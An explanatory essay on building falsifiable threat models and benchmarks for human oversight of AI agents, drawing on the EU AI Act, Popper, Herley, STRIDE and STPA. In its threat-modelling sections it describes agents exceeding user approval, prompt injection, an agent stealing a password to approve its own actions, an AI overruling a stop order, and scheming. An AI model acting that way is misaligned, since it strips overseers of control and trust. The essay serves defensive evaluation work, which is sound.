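# Designing Falsifiable Threat Models for Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Before Running Benchmarks

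## What human oversight, threat models and benchmarks are

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change what the system does or reverse its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition. Companies and legislators treat such supervision as a safeguard because they expect the person to notice when the system goes wrong and stop it. Whether the person does so is an empirical question, but it is hard to test, partly because "oversight" covers several different jobs, and partly because people can make almost any test result look reassuring once they have seen it.

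The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "human in the loop" narrowly in its glossary, to mean that people review and approve a system's actions before the system executes them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the phrase to any approach in which people take an active part in the system's operation, even by labelling data. For testing a safeguard, it is more useful to define human-in-the-loop oversight between these two, as an arrangement in which a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops an AI system while it operates. The overseer is the person in that role, who is sometimes a specialist but often the system's own user, who also has work to finish.

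### Three jobs under one name

The most literal form of human oversight is approving an AI agent's actions one by one. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and editing files without a person spelling out each step. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can show its user a command and wait for a click before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), one developer can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) now allows or blocks each action, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves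 for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Monitoring a running system is a different job, because the system carries on if the overseer does nothing. The overseer must notice unprompted that something is wrong and act in time to make a difference. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025) gives the example of a mental health support chatbot, where the patient is the user and a member of staff follows the conversation for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. Supervising autonomous vehicles is similar but leaves much less time to react.

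Another form of oversight is reviewing finished outputs. At the company Nuro, research agents work overnight and leave pull requests (packages of proposed code changes) for engineers to review by morning. A university admissions committee that receives recommendations from an AI tool is also reviewing finished outputs. These reviewers may have more time and can see the whole result, though not necessarily how the system reached it. That may be tolerable for a tool that only makes recommendations, but it often isn't for an agent, which can delete files, leak private data or make an unauthorised payment and still produce an output that looks fine. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, and that someone has to assess its operations as they happen.

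Evidence about one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence about the others. Users' behaviour differs even between two dialogues in the same product. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This difference shows that "a human approves it" is too broad a description to test, though neither figure shows that the users judged well.

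### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to serve that purpose. An action that would avert the harm must be available, and the person must be able to carry it out, know that it is called for, and want to do it. From these requirements they derive four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside an assembly robot with a broken stop button lacks this power, however closely they watch. So does a reviewer whose objections the organisation ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call choices like pressing that button or raising those objections "pseudo-options", because they only seem to give the person influence.

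Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but a physician who knows too little about a disease to recognise a wrong diagnosis cannot usefully oversee a system that diagnoses it, even with full authority to overrule the system.

The third condition, self-control, requires that overseers be able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who watches over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. Ditz and colleagues add coercion, since a person under threat is no longer really in control of their actions.

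The last requirement is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have the necessary power, knowledge and self-control and still deliberately override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Milder cases are probably more common. A hiring manager who is supposed to invite only the best candidates may also have to correct unfairness in the system's shortlist, and these two duties can conflict.

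Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met, and that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. They also grant that effectiveness comes in degrees. They deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since the answer varies with the setting. The four conditions are therefore a good guide to where oversight may fail, but they don't yet set a standard that oversight could fail to meet. After any missed error, a defender of the arrangement can reply that the overseer's knowledge was not sufficient on that occasion, which leaves the definition intact. Anyone who wants to test oversight first has to specify how much knowledge and power would be sufficient in that setting.

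### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act, which sets special rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers, the firms that develop these systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

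Most of the detail concerns what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
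- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Under an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

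Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this division of duties fits the psychology of automation bias poorly, because the provider must enable awareness of the bias while many of its causes lie in the deployer's workplace. They also note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

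Of the four conditions, Article 14 covers knowledge and the power to intervene well, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions. The article also does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, or how quickly, which is a larger gap for anyone who hopes to test compliance. A provider could supply every item on the list and still not know whether its overseers stop any errors.

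The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety legislation listed in Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, says that Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and gives the original general date as 2 August 2026. One reason the regulation's preamble gives for the delay is the late arrival of the technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply in practice. Systems on the market before the new dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply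 by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Threat models and benchmarks

A threat model is a written statement of what is to be protected, what could cause harm, what that cause can do and know, and what the safeguard is claimed to achieve. Producing one is called threat modelling. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as a structured way to work out how a threat leads to harm, and lists the cases that large AI developers commonly consider: their products helping someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or automating AI research.

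Threat modelling comes from computer security. Ditz and colleagues describe its usual four steps. Analysts first define the scope, typically by drawing how data flows through the system and marking the entry points, the boundaries between levels of privilege and the assets worth protecting. They then identify threats, look for countermeasures, and check whether they have missed anything important. Ditz and colleagues apply this method to oversight itself, which is useful because an attacker who can bribe, threaten or mislead the overseer may not need to attack the AI.

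But not every threat involves an attacker. The threat model in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, for example by assuming a shared resource is a private test copy. Instructions hidden in a file or web page may hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. The list omits users who want to cause harm. This makes some sense when the user is also the overseer, but it would be a serious omission in a product where someone else oversees the agent.

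A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to represent some wider ability or property. An oversight benchmark might consist of 200 commands from a coding agent, 20 of them designed to be dangerous, with the score being the share of those 20 that reviewers refuse. The score describes only how those reviewers handled those commands on that day. It matters because of the wider property it is meant to represent, and the threat model has to connect the two.

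A threat model complete enough to test has these parts:

- the system, what it could harm, and the point at which the overseer can step in;
- the source of failure (honest error, an outside attacker, a misusing user or the model's own aims), with what it can do and what it knows;
- the overseer, including what they see, how long they have, what they can change and how they may fail;
- a research question with a comparator, the condition against which to measure oversight, such as the AI running alone;
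- a refuting result, the observation that the authors agree beforehand would count against their claim;
- a success criterion, the numerical rule that decides whether the claim is supported, refuted or undecided;
- the benchmark, with reasons for thinking that its tasks resemble the real work;
- a dated record of all this, made before anyone knows the results.

### Why the order matters

A team that runs a benchmark without first writing a threat model can interpret very different results as success. Suppose its reviewers see 1,000 recorded agent actions and approve 970. The team could conclude that the agent rarely proposes anything bad and that the reviewers agree. If they had approved only 700, the team could conclude that the reviewers were vigilant.

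A 97% approval rate does not show whether reviewers catch dangerous actions. If 30 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, reviewers who refused exactly those 30 would have a 97% approval rate. Reviewers who refused 30 actions at random would have the same rate, but on average they would stop about one dangerous action and approve the other 29. Anthropic reports the same rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. It says that most of the requests were probably safe, but that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic ran a separate study in which it swapped a clearly dangerous command into each session.

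A team that knows which actions are dangerous can still interpret its test results in more than one way. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the check missed 17% of them. The company wrote that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The check is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for someone who had been reading every request carefully. Both readings are fair, so a team that hasn't named its comparator before the test can pick whichever makes the product look better.

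## What makes a claim about oversight falsifiable

If a team can read every test result as good news, its confidence in human oversight doesn't depend on the results. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper treated this ability to fit any result as a serious defect in a theory, though a theory's supporters often see it as a strength. He held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. Herley and van Oorschot (2017) recall his best-known contrast in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. Popper thought that adherents of Marxist theory and Freudian analysis could fit any observation to them, whereas Einstein's theory of relativity made predictions that could have turned out wrong.

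Vague wording is enough to make a claim fit any evidence. Herley and van Oorschot give the example "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge". Every Scot who goes without sugar supports the claim, and any Scot who takes sugar can be dismissed as not a true Scot. "Meaningful human oversight prevents serious harm" works the same way if nobody has defined "meaningful" beforehand. The word "sufficient" in the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues has the same weakness. Having to state in advance what evidence would refute a claim forces people to make such words precise.

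### What observation can show about a safeguard

Cormac Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that we can learn that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but we can never observe that it is secure, because security concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. Similarly, a company whose reviewers have approved an agent's actions for a year without incident can't tell from that record whether the reviewers are excellent or the agent proposed nothing dangerous.

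A prediction of harm is also unfalsifiable if it has no deadline. Years of safe use do not contradict the claim that an attacker will guess a six-character bank password, since the guess may still come. (Herley mentions that he has used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble.) Similarly, no amount of time without a disaster can refute the claim that "an agent without human approval will eventually cause a disaster." The claim that "an agent without human approval will destroy production data within 90 days" can be refuted, because the 90 days may pass without the agent destroying any.

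Herley next distinguishes what is sufficient for security from what is necessary. If human approval is sufficient, every system with human approval will avoid harm, so a single harmful action that a reviewer approved refutes the claim. The claim that human approval is necessary means that every system without it will come to harm. To refute that, we would have to find a system without human approval that is safe, but we can only find one that has been safe so far.

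One approved system that causes harm would refute the claim that human approval is sufficient to avoid harm. Refuting the claim that approval is necessary would take an unapproved system that never causes harm, and we can never confirm that we have found one, because any system might still cause harm later. If we limit the claim to avoiding harm for 90 days, it becomes testable, because we can observe whether an unapproved system causes harm in that time.

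Evidence that approval stopped a harmful action does not show that nothing else would have stopped it. Herley points out that the same evidence can support claims that a measure is sufficient and claims that it is necessary, but only the sufficiency claims can be refuted. New incidents can therefore justify adding safeguards, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley thinks unnecessary measures are most wasteful when they take repeated human effort, as passwords do. Approval prompts also take repeated effort, and useless prompts use up attention that reviewers need for useful ones.

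The more modest claim that "human approval makes the agent safer" is still hard to falsify. If teams that use approval have the same outcomes as teams that don't, a defender can reply that approval helps only when something goes wrong, just as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. The harm may also be too rare to show up in the comparison. Herley calculates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, detecting the effect of a countermeasure would probably require observing millions of users for several years.

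His remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that seeing no difference under those conditions refutes the claim. The conditions must be checkable, which rules out "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. For approval, the natural condition is that the agent has just proposed a dangerous action. Researchers can plant such an action instead of waiting years for a real one.

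### Why the claim needs a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, proposals for defences against adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a machine learning system err) are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

A claim about oversight can be unfalsifiable or too easily falsified. "Properly trained reviewers will stop realistic attacks" is unfalsifiable, because after any successful attack the defender can say that the training wasn't proper or the attack wasn't realistic. "No harmful action will ever get past our reviewers" is trivially falsifiable, because it is refuted if an attacker takes over one reviewer's account or a tired reviewer misses one bad command. Neither event shows much about whether the reviewers are good at their normal work. A threat model avoids both problems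 by specifying the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the source of failure.

The threat model also determines which results refute a claim. Suppose researchers claim only that their defence withstands changes to an image below a given size, by a given measure. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside those limits does not break the defence, but is worth publishing because it may show that the defence has little practical use. Similarly, a bribed reviewer does not refute a claim about an agent's honest mistakes, though the bribe might still be a good reason not to rely on that reviewer.

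A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the premise was "asserted, not demonstrated", and offers counterexamples. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty code deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems.

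Whether these incidents refute the premise depends on what "severe harm" means and what "default oversight" consists of. Google DeepMind's paper did not define the first and described the second only in abstract terms. The external reviewers adopted their own definition of severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets this definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital's loss does not. A lower threshold would make the premise plainly false, but without any threshold or concrete description of the oversight, a defender can dismiss every counterexample.

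In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) carried the premise over into a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company, then withdrew it, reasoning that an argument that cannot fail gives the case no support. They replaced it with the claim that the company's checks will detect at least E of the attempts that a stated kind of adversary would make, at a false-positive rate the developers can work with. The safety case holds for three months and for one configuration of the agent. If the model version, its supporting software or its permissions change, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the company has rerun the evaluations. The new claim is a big improvement, but no test result can contradict it until someone sets values for E and for the acceptable false-positive rate.

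### Setting a challenge that someone could win

Cryptographers have a stricter notion of falsifiability. Many of their schemes rest on unproved assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, proposes judging these assumptions by how easily someone could show them to be false. He formulates an assumption as the claim that no adversary working for at most time t can solve a random problem of size n with probability above ε.

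To make the assumption falsifiable, the designer publishes a random challenge for anyone to solve. Naor calls whoever attempts it the falsifier. If the assumption is false, some falsifier must be able to solve the challenge in reasonable time with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Anyone who can solve the challenge must also be able to break the assumption, since otherwise a solution wouldn't show that the assumption is false.

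Naor grades assumptions by how much computation it takes to set the challenge and check an answer. An assumption is "efficiently falsifiable" if the amount of computation depends on log(1/ε), which stays small even when ε is tiny. It is "falsifiable" if the amount depends on 1/ε, and "somewhat falsifiable" if the checker may have to run the falsifier's program to see whether it works. Some assumptions fit none of these grades because it isn't clear whether the adversary has won.

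Much of this applies to human overseers. A claim about reviewers can state what a red team (people who play the attacker) may do, how long it has, and what share of its attempts may succeed. A planted failure also has a clear outcome, since the reviewer either approved the command or did not. The closest match in Naor's paper is a test for generators of random-looking numbers. The falsifier receives many pairs of strings, one truly random and one from the generator, and has to tell them apart more often than chance. In an oversight test, the reviewer has to tell bad actions from sound ones, but here the reviewer's failure refutes the claim. Both tests measure a rate and need a secret answer key. Naor prefers challenges that anyone can check, because a secret key requires a trusted party who won't leak it. A company that tests its own reviewers has the same problem.

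If reviewers miss one dangerous action in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 planted actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. The number of planted actions needed grows with 1/ε, where ε is the miss rate, so a claim about reviewers can be falsifiable in Naor's sense but hardly efficiently falsifiable.

Naor can often prove that solving the challenge and breaking the assumption are about equally hard. Nobody can prove this about human reviewers, who may read more carefully when they know they are being tested and less carefully at the end of a long week. A red team that fails against alert reviewers has therefore not shown how the same reviewers would do on an ordinary day. It can also be hard to say whether oversight failed, as when an agent talks its reviewer into approving a plan that is merely unwise. The claim would need a more precise definition of harm before anyone could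 set a challenge.

### When a prediction fails

Even a clearly failed prediction doesn't show which belief was wrong. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that we cannot test a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction leaves open how we should respond. In Gillies's account, a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O. If O doesn't occur, T and A cannot both be true, but we cannot tell from logic alone which to give up.

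Suppose a team claims that its reviewers refuse at least 90% of destructive commands, but in the test they refuse only 60%. The prediction also relied on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the planted commands were destructive and that the screen displayed them in full. The team can keep its claim by saying that the screen didn't display the commands in full, and it probably has a commercial reason to do so.

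Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right, though. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were no further planets. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Their explanation was legitimate because it led to a new prediction that could also have failed. A team that blames the screen should likewise repair it and predict that fresh reviewers will reach 90%. Better still, the team can check its auxiliary assumptions before the test, by having independent engineers confirm that each planted command is destructive and by recording what reviewers see, which leaves much less room to blame those assumptions later.

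### What a severe test adds

A claim can be falsifiable, survive a test and still have very little evidence behind it. Suppose testers plant three destructive commands and the reviewers refuse all three. This result fits the claim that the reviewers catch at least 90% of such commands, but reviewers who catch only 70% would also refuse all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) states that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, meaning one that probably would have found the hypothesis false if it were false. Mayo (2006) argues that Popper could not supply such tests because he limited himself to deductive logic, which cannot establish that a false claim would probably fail. If reviewers must catch at least 18 of 20 planted commands to pass, those with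 a true catch rate of 70% would pass only about 3.5% of the time, assuming independent trials. Passing this test is much better evidence than passing one with only three commands.

If the planted commands are far more blatant than real ones, poor reviewers will pass however many the test includes. A test can also miss part of the claim. Herley and van Oorschot use the example "all ravens are black and the Loch Ness monster exists". Every black raven is consistent with this claim, but looking at ravens does not test whether the monster exists. Similarly, if a vendor claims that reviewers catch destructive commands and would also notice if the model was deceiving them, a test that contains only destructive commands leaves the part about deception untested.

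### Rewriting a slogan in three stages

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends replacing nominal human-in-the-loop claims with explicit tests of reviewing power. "A human in the loop keeps the agent safe" is a nominal claim of this kind. It does not specify the human's job, the agent, the harm or the period, so the first stage is to name the job, the agent and the harm:

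> Developers who approve a coding agent's commands one by one will stop commands that would destroy production data.

An incident could now count against the claim. But if "will stop" means every time, one slip refutes it, and if it means usually, it is unclear how many slips would. It is also unclear whether the claim covers a developer whom an attacker has tricked. The second stage adds the source of failure and the working conditions:

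> When the agent proposes such a command by mistake and the screen shows it in full, developers who handle up to 100 requests a day will refuse most of these commands and approve most sound ones.

This excludes attackers, and it rules out developers who simply refuse everything. What remains vague is "most", and there is still no time limit. The third stage supplies numbers and a period:

> Over four weeks, with the current version of the agent, 40 developers will refuse at least 90% of the destructive commands that testers plant among their requests, and no more than 5% of the sound ones.

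The team can now specify a result that would refute the claim. If the testers plant 200 commands, that result could be the developers refusing fewer than 160 of them, or refusing more than 10% of the sound commands. 175 refusals would be below 90%, but developers who catch 90% on average could easily refuse only 175 by chance. They would almost never refuse fewer than 160, so the team could not attribute such a result to bad luck.

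### What a bounded test is worth

The final version of the claim is much narrower than the slogan. It does not cover attackers, later versions of the agent or anything after the fourth week. A critic could fairly object that real threats are not limited in these ways, so passing the test is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

The critic is largely right about what passing a bounded test shows. Carlini and colleagues concede the same point about image research, much of which considers only small, precisely limited changes to an image. A defence that withstands those changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but they think a defence that fails against them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Failing a bounded test is therefore evidence about attacks well outside its bounds. If developers approve plainly visible destructive commands that the agent proposed by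 mistake, they are unlikely to do better when an attacker has disguised the commands. This inference is somewhat weaker for people than for image classifiers, since developers who expect an attack may look harder, but a company would need evidence of that before relying on it.

Removing the bounds would not solve the critic's problem, because no incident-free period, however long, can establish a promise of safety against every threat. Tests can at least support a bounded claim, and how strongly they support it depends on how hard the testers tried to refute it. Carlini and colleagues want researchers who build a defence to then try as hard as they can to break it, using attacks designed for that defence.

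For the worst harms, even a severe test of reviewers is not enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* states that assurance for systems that could cause severe harm typically requires failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system's behaviour alone. A trial with 200 planted commands is far too small to show a failure rate that low. If one approved command could do that much damage, the company also needs safeguards that still work when the reviewer is wrong, such as backups or tighter limits on what the agent may do.

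## Describing the system and the source of failure

To bound a claim about oversight, a team has to describe the system the overseer works in and the source of the bad actions the overseer should catch. If the description has gaps, the test will have them too. For example, a team that leaves the approval screen out of its description may test only whether developers refuse dangerous commands, and never notice that the screen cuts long commands short.

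### Drawing the system

Ditz and colleagues, mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyse human oversight as if it were a computer application so they can apply the usual four steps of threat modelling. They define the scope with a data-flow diagram of six nodes: the users, the AI system, the overseer, the software the overseer uses, the overseer's superiors, and an external advisory board.

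Users send inputs to the AI system, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseer. The AI system sends operating data to the overseer, who can respond with a correction or a shutdown. The overseer's software turns the operating data into advice. Superiors receive reports and give instructions, and the advisory board supplies guidelines. Only the overseer has a link to every other node.

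Dashed lines in the diagram mark privilege boundaries, which separate parties with different rights. Ditz and colleagues include the right to intervene among these. They draw boundaries between the overseer and four other parties (the users, the AI system, the superiors and the board), and another between the users and the AI system. The boundary between the overseer and the AI matters most for oversight, because the overseer must be able to stop the AI without the AI being able to override the overseer. If an attack removes that boundary, oversight has ended, even if a person is still assigned to the overseer's role.

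The scope also includes entry points, such as the overseer's login; exit points, such as reports to superiors; and the assets that need protection. Some assets are ordinary, like passwords and patient records. Ditz and colleagues also count the four conditions of effective oversight as assets, so an analyst can record an attack's damage to the overseer's knowledge or intentions just as they would record damage to a database.

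A real deployment rarely matches the general diagram. In one medical example, an AI system helps doctors diagnose eye disease from retina scans, and the doctors both use and oversee the system. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands also fills both roles.

One simplification in the diagram could mislead a team planning a test. The diagram shows the overseer passing the operating data to the software, and Ditz and colleagues treat a direct route from the AI to the software as equivalent because it crosses no new privilege boundary. The routes are equivalent in terms of privileges, but they can leave the overseer with different information. If software selects and shortens what the developer sees, the developer cannot catch anything the software left out. The threat model should therefore state, for every arrow that ends at the overseer, what information arrives and what removes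 information on the way.

### Looking for attacks with STRIDE

To find threats, Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six classes of threat:

- Spoofing means acting under a false identity. An attacker could trick an overseer into revealing a password, or an AI agent could use its tools to obtain one and approve its own actions. The logs would then show a human approval.
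- Tampering is malicious modification. Someone could corrupt the AI's training data or slip instructions into its inputs, so that it stops behaving as the overseer has learned to expect.
- Repudiation, as Ditz and colleagues use the term, covers forbidden operations that the system fails to track. A bribed overseer could approve such an operation and then edit the log.
- Information disclosure is reading data without permission. Anyone who intercepts the traffic between the AI and the overseer can learn how the oversight works.
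- Denial of service makes a system unavailable. In the medical example, the retina scanner can keep running while an attack has shut down the clinic's network, so examinations could continue without effective oversight.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining rights that one should not have. An AI system with rights similar to the overseer's could overrule an order to stop.

The classes overlap. In the medical example, Ditz and colleagues list interference with a doctor's computer under repudiation but describe it as tampering. The overlap does little harm in a search for threats, but it would make a count of threats per class fairly meaningless.

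For the third step, Ditz and colleagues propose six countermeasures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about the system's components, training for overseers, and red teaming. The training covers manipulation tactics, ways to report threats, and rules on conflicts of interest. They call the list a minimal set and do not estimate how much any measure helps, so a company could adopt all six without knowing what share of bad actions gets past its overseers.

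They leave the final review to their discussion, where they advise practitioners to add threats from their own hardware and software and to estimate how easy each is to exploit and how much damage it could do.

Their analysis is about security, and it omits many failures that involve no attacker. Suppose a coding agent mistakes a production database for a test copy and deletes it. The agent had permission to delete, and the developer who approved the command had a valid password and good intentions. None of the six classes would prompt an analyst to look for this accident.

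### Looking for unsafe control with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits such accidents better. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, of which preventing component failures is only one part. Engineers already use STPA in the aviation, rail and car industries.

The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as the permanent loss of customer data. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, and the wind direction is part of the environment. For a coding agent, running a command that deletes production data could be a hazard, and whether an outside backup service worked last night might be part of the environment.

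Leveson and Thomas warn against naming causes such as "operator is distracted" at this stage, because analysts who do so tend to overlook other causes. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify which condition is unsafe. The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a constraint, such as "the system must not run commands that delete production data." A second constraint can cover what must happen if the system does run them, such as "someone must detect the deletion and restore the data."

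Next comes a model of the control structure. The developer is a controller, whose control actions are to approve, refuse or stop, and whose feedback is the text on the screen. The analyst then goes through the ways in which each control action, or its absence, could lead to a hazard:

- The controller does not provide it. The agent is deleting the wrong files, and the developer does not stop it.
- The controller provides it when it causes harm. The developer approves a command that deletes production data.
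- The timing or order is wrong. The developer stops the agent halfway through moving a database, after it has removed the old records and before it has saved the new ones.
- The duration is wrong. The developer allows a type of command for one task, and the permission stays in force long afterwards.

Each entry can become a requirement that states what a controller shall or shall not do under a given condition (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). For example, the developer shall not approve a deletion while the agent is connected to production. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, expect that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to prevent because an AI system can act much faster than the person controlling it.

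The last step is to explain why a controller would act unsafely. Often the reason is that its process model is wrong. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes a process model as the controller's beliefs about the current state of the process, how that state can change, and how its variables should relate to each other. For example, a developer might believe that the agent is connected to the test database, as it was ten minutes ago, when it is now connected to the customer database. The agent follows its instructions, the screen displays the command correctly, and the developer approves the command under the sensible rule that deletions in the test database are fine. The customer data is deleted even though no component failed. The remedy is better feedback, in this case a screen that names the connected database.

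An overseer's beliefs about the AI model can go out of date too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists as a hazard a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Under the corresponding constraint, the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In one scenario, a team detects an attempt to steal data but delays the shutdown to finish a high-priority project. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. STRIDE has no obvious category for ordinary deadline pressure.

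Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He compared STPA with a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison does not show that STPA would beat another systematic method, and he does not claim that it would. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, although Google made that judgement in hindsight.

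STPA is weak at analysing hostile people. Leveson and Thomas say it also works for security, and a guide from the Finnish research organisation VTT includes an optional security extension. But Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues left malevolent people out of their analysis, and nothing in the basic steps makes an analyst consider how an opponent would respond once a particular weakness is removed. It makes sense to use STPA to work out what the overseer must do and know, and STRIDE to examine each point where someone could interfere.

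### Why a list of threats is not yet a prediction

No test of overseers could contradict the statement "an attacker may bribe an overseer", because it is true whether this happens every week or never. The claim that a list of threats is complete would be falsifiable, since one missing threat would refute it, but few analysts make that claim. Ditz and colleagues call their list a starting point, and Barrett and colleagues know of no technique that guarantees finding every hazard.

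The VTT guide assigns Risk Priority Numbers to identify the most critical results of an STPA. This ranking helps a team decide what to examine first, but it does not predict how often overseers will catch a problem. A high rank is compatible with their catching it every time or never.

To get a prediction, the team has to take one threat and add the circumstances, the observable response and a rate. The mistaken belief about the test database could become:

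> Developers will approve at least half of the deletions aimed at production when the screen does not name the connected database, and fewer than one in ten when it does.

The figures are illustrative, but either sentence could turn out to be wrong. STPA helped find the circumstances, and the team had to supply the rates.

### Describing what produces the bad action

Carlini and colleagues describe an adversary by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds the computing effort an attack takes. Time, money or the number of attempts is more likely to limit an attack on human overseers, so "budget" is a better heading for this fourth entry. A fifth entry should cover whether the adversary can adapt to the safeguard.

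The attacker's goal defines what counts as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that people who defend against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not harmless ones that look malicious. Attackers of oversight will usually want a bad action approved, but someone who wants to halt a company's work could succeed just as well by getting overseers to refuse sound actions.

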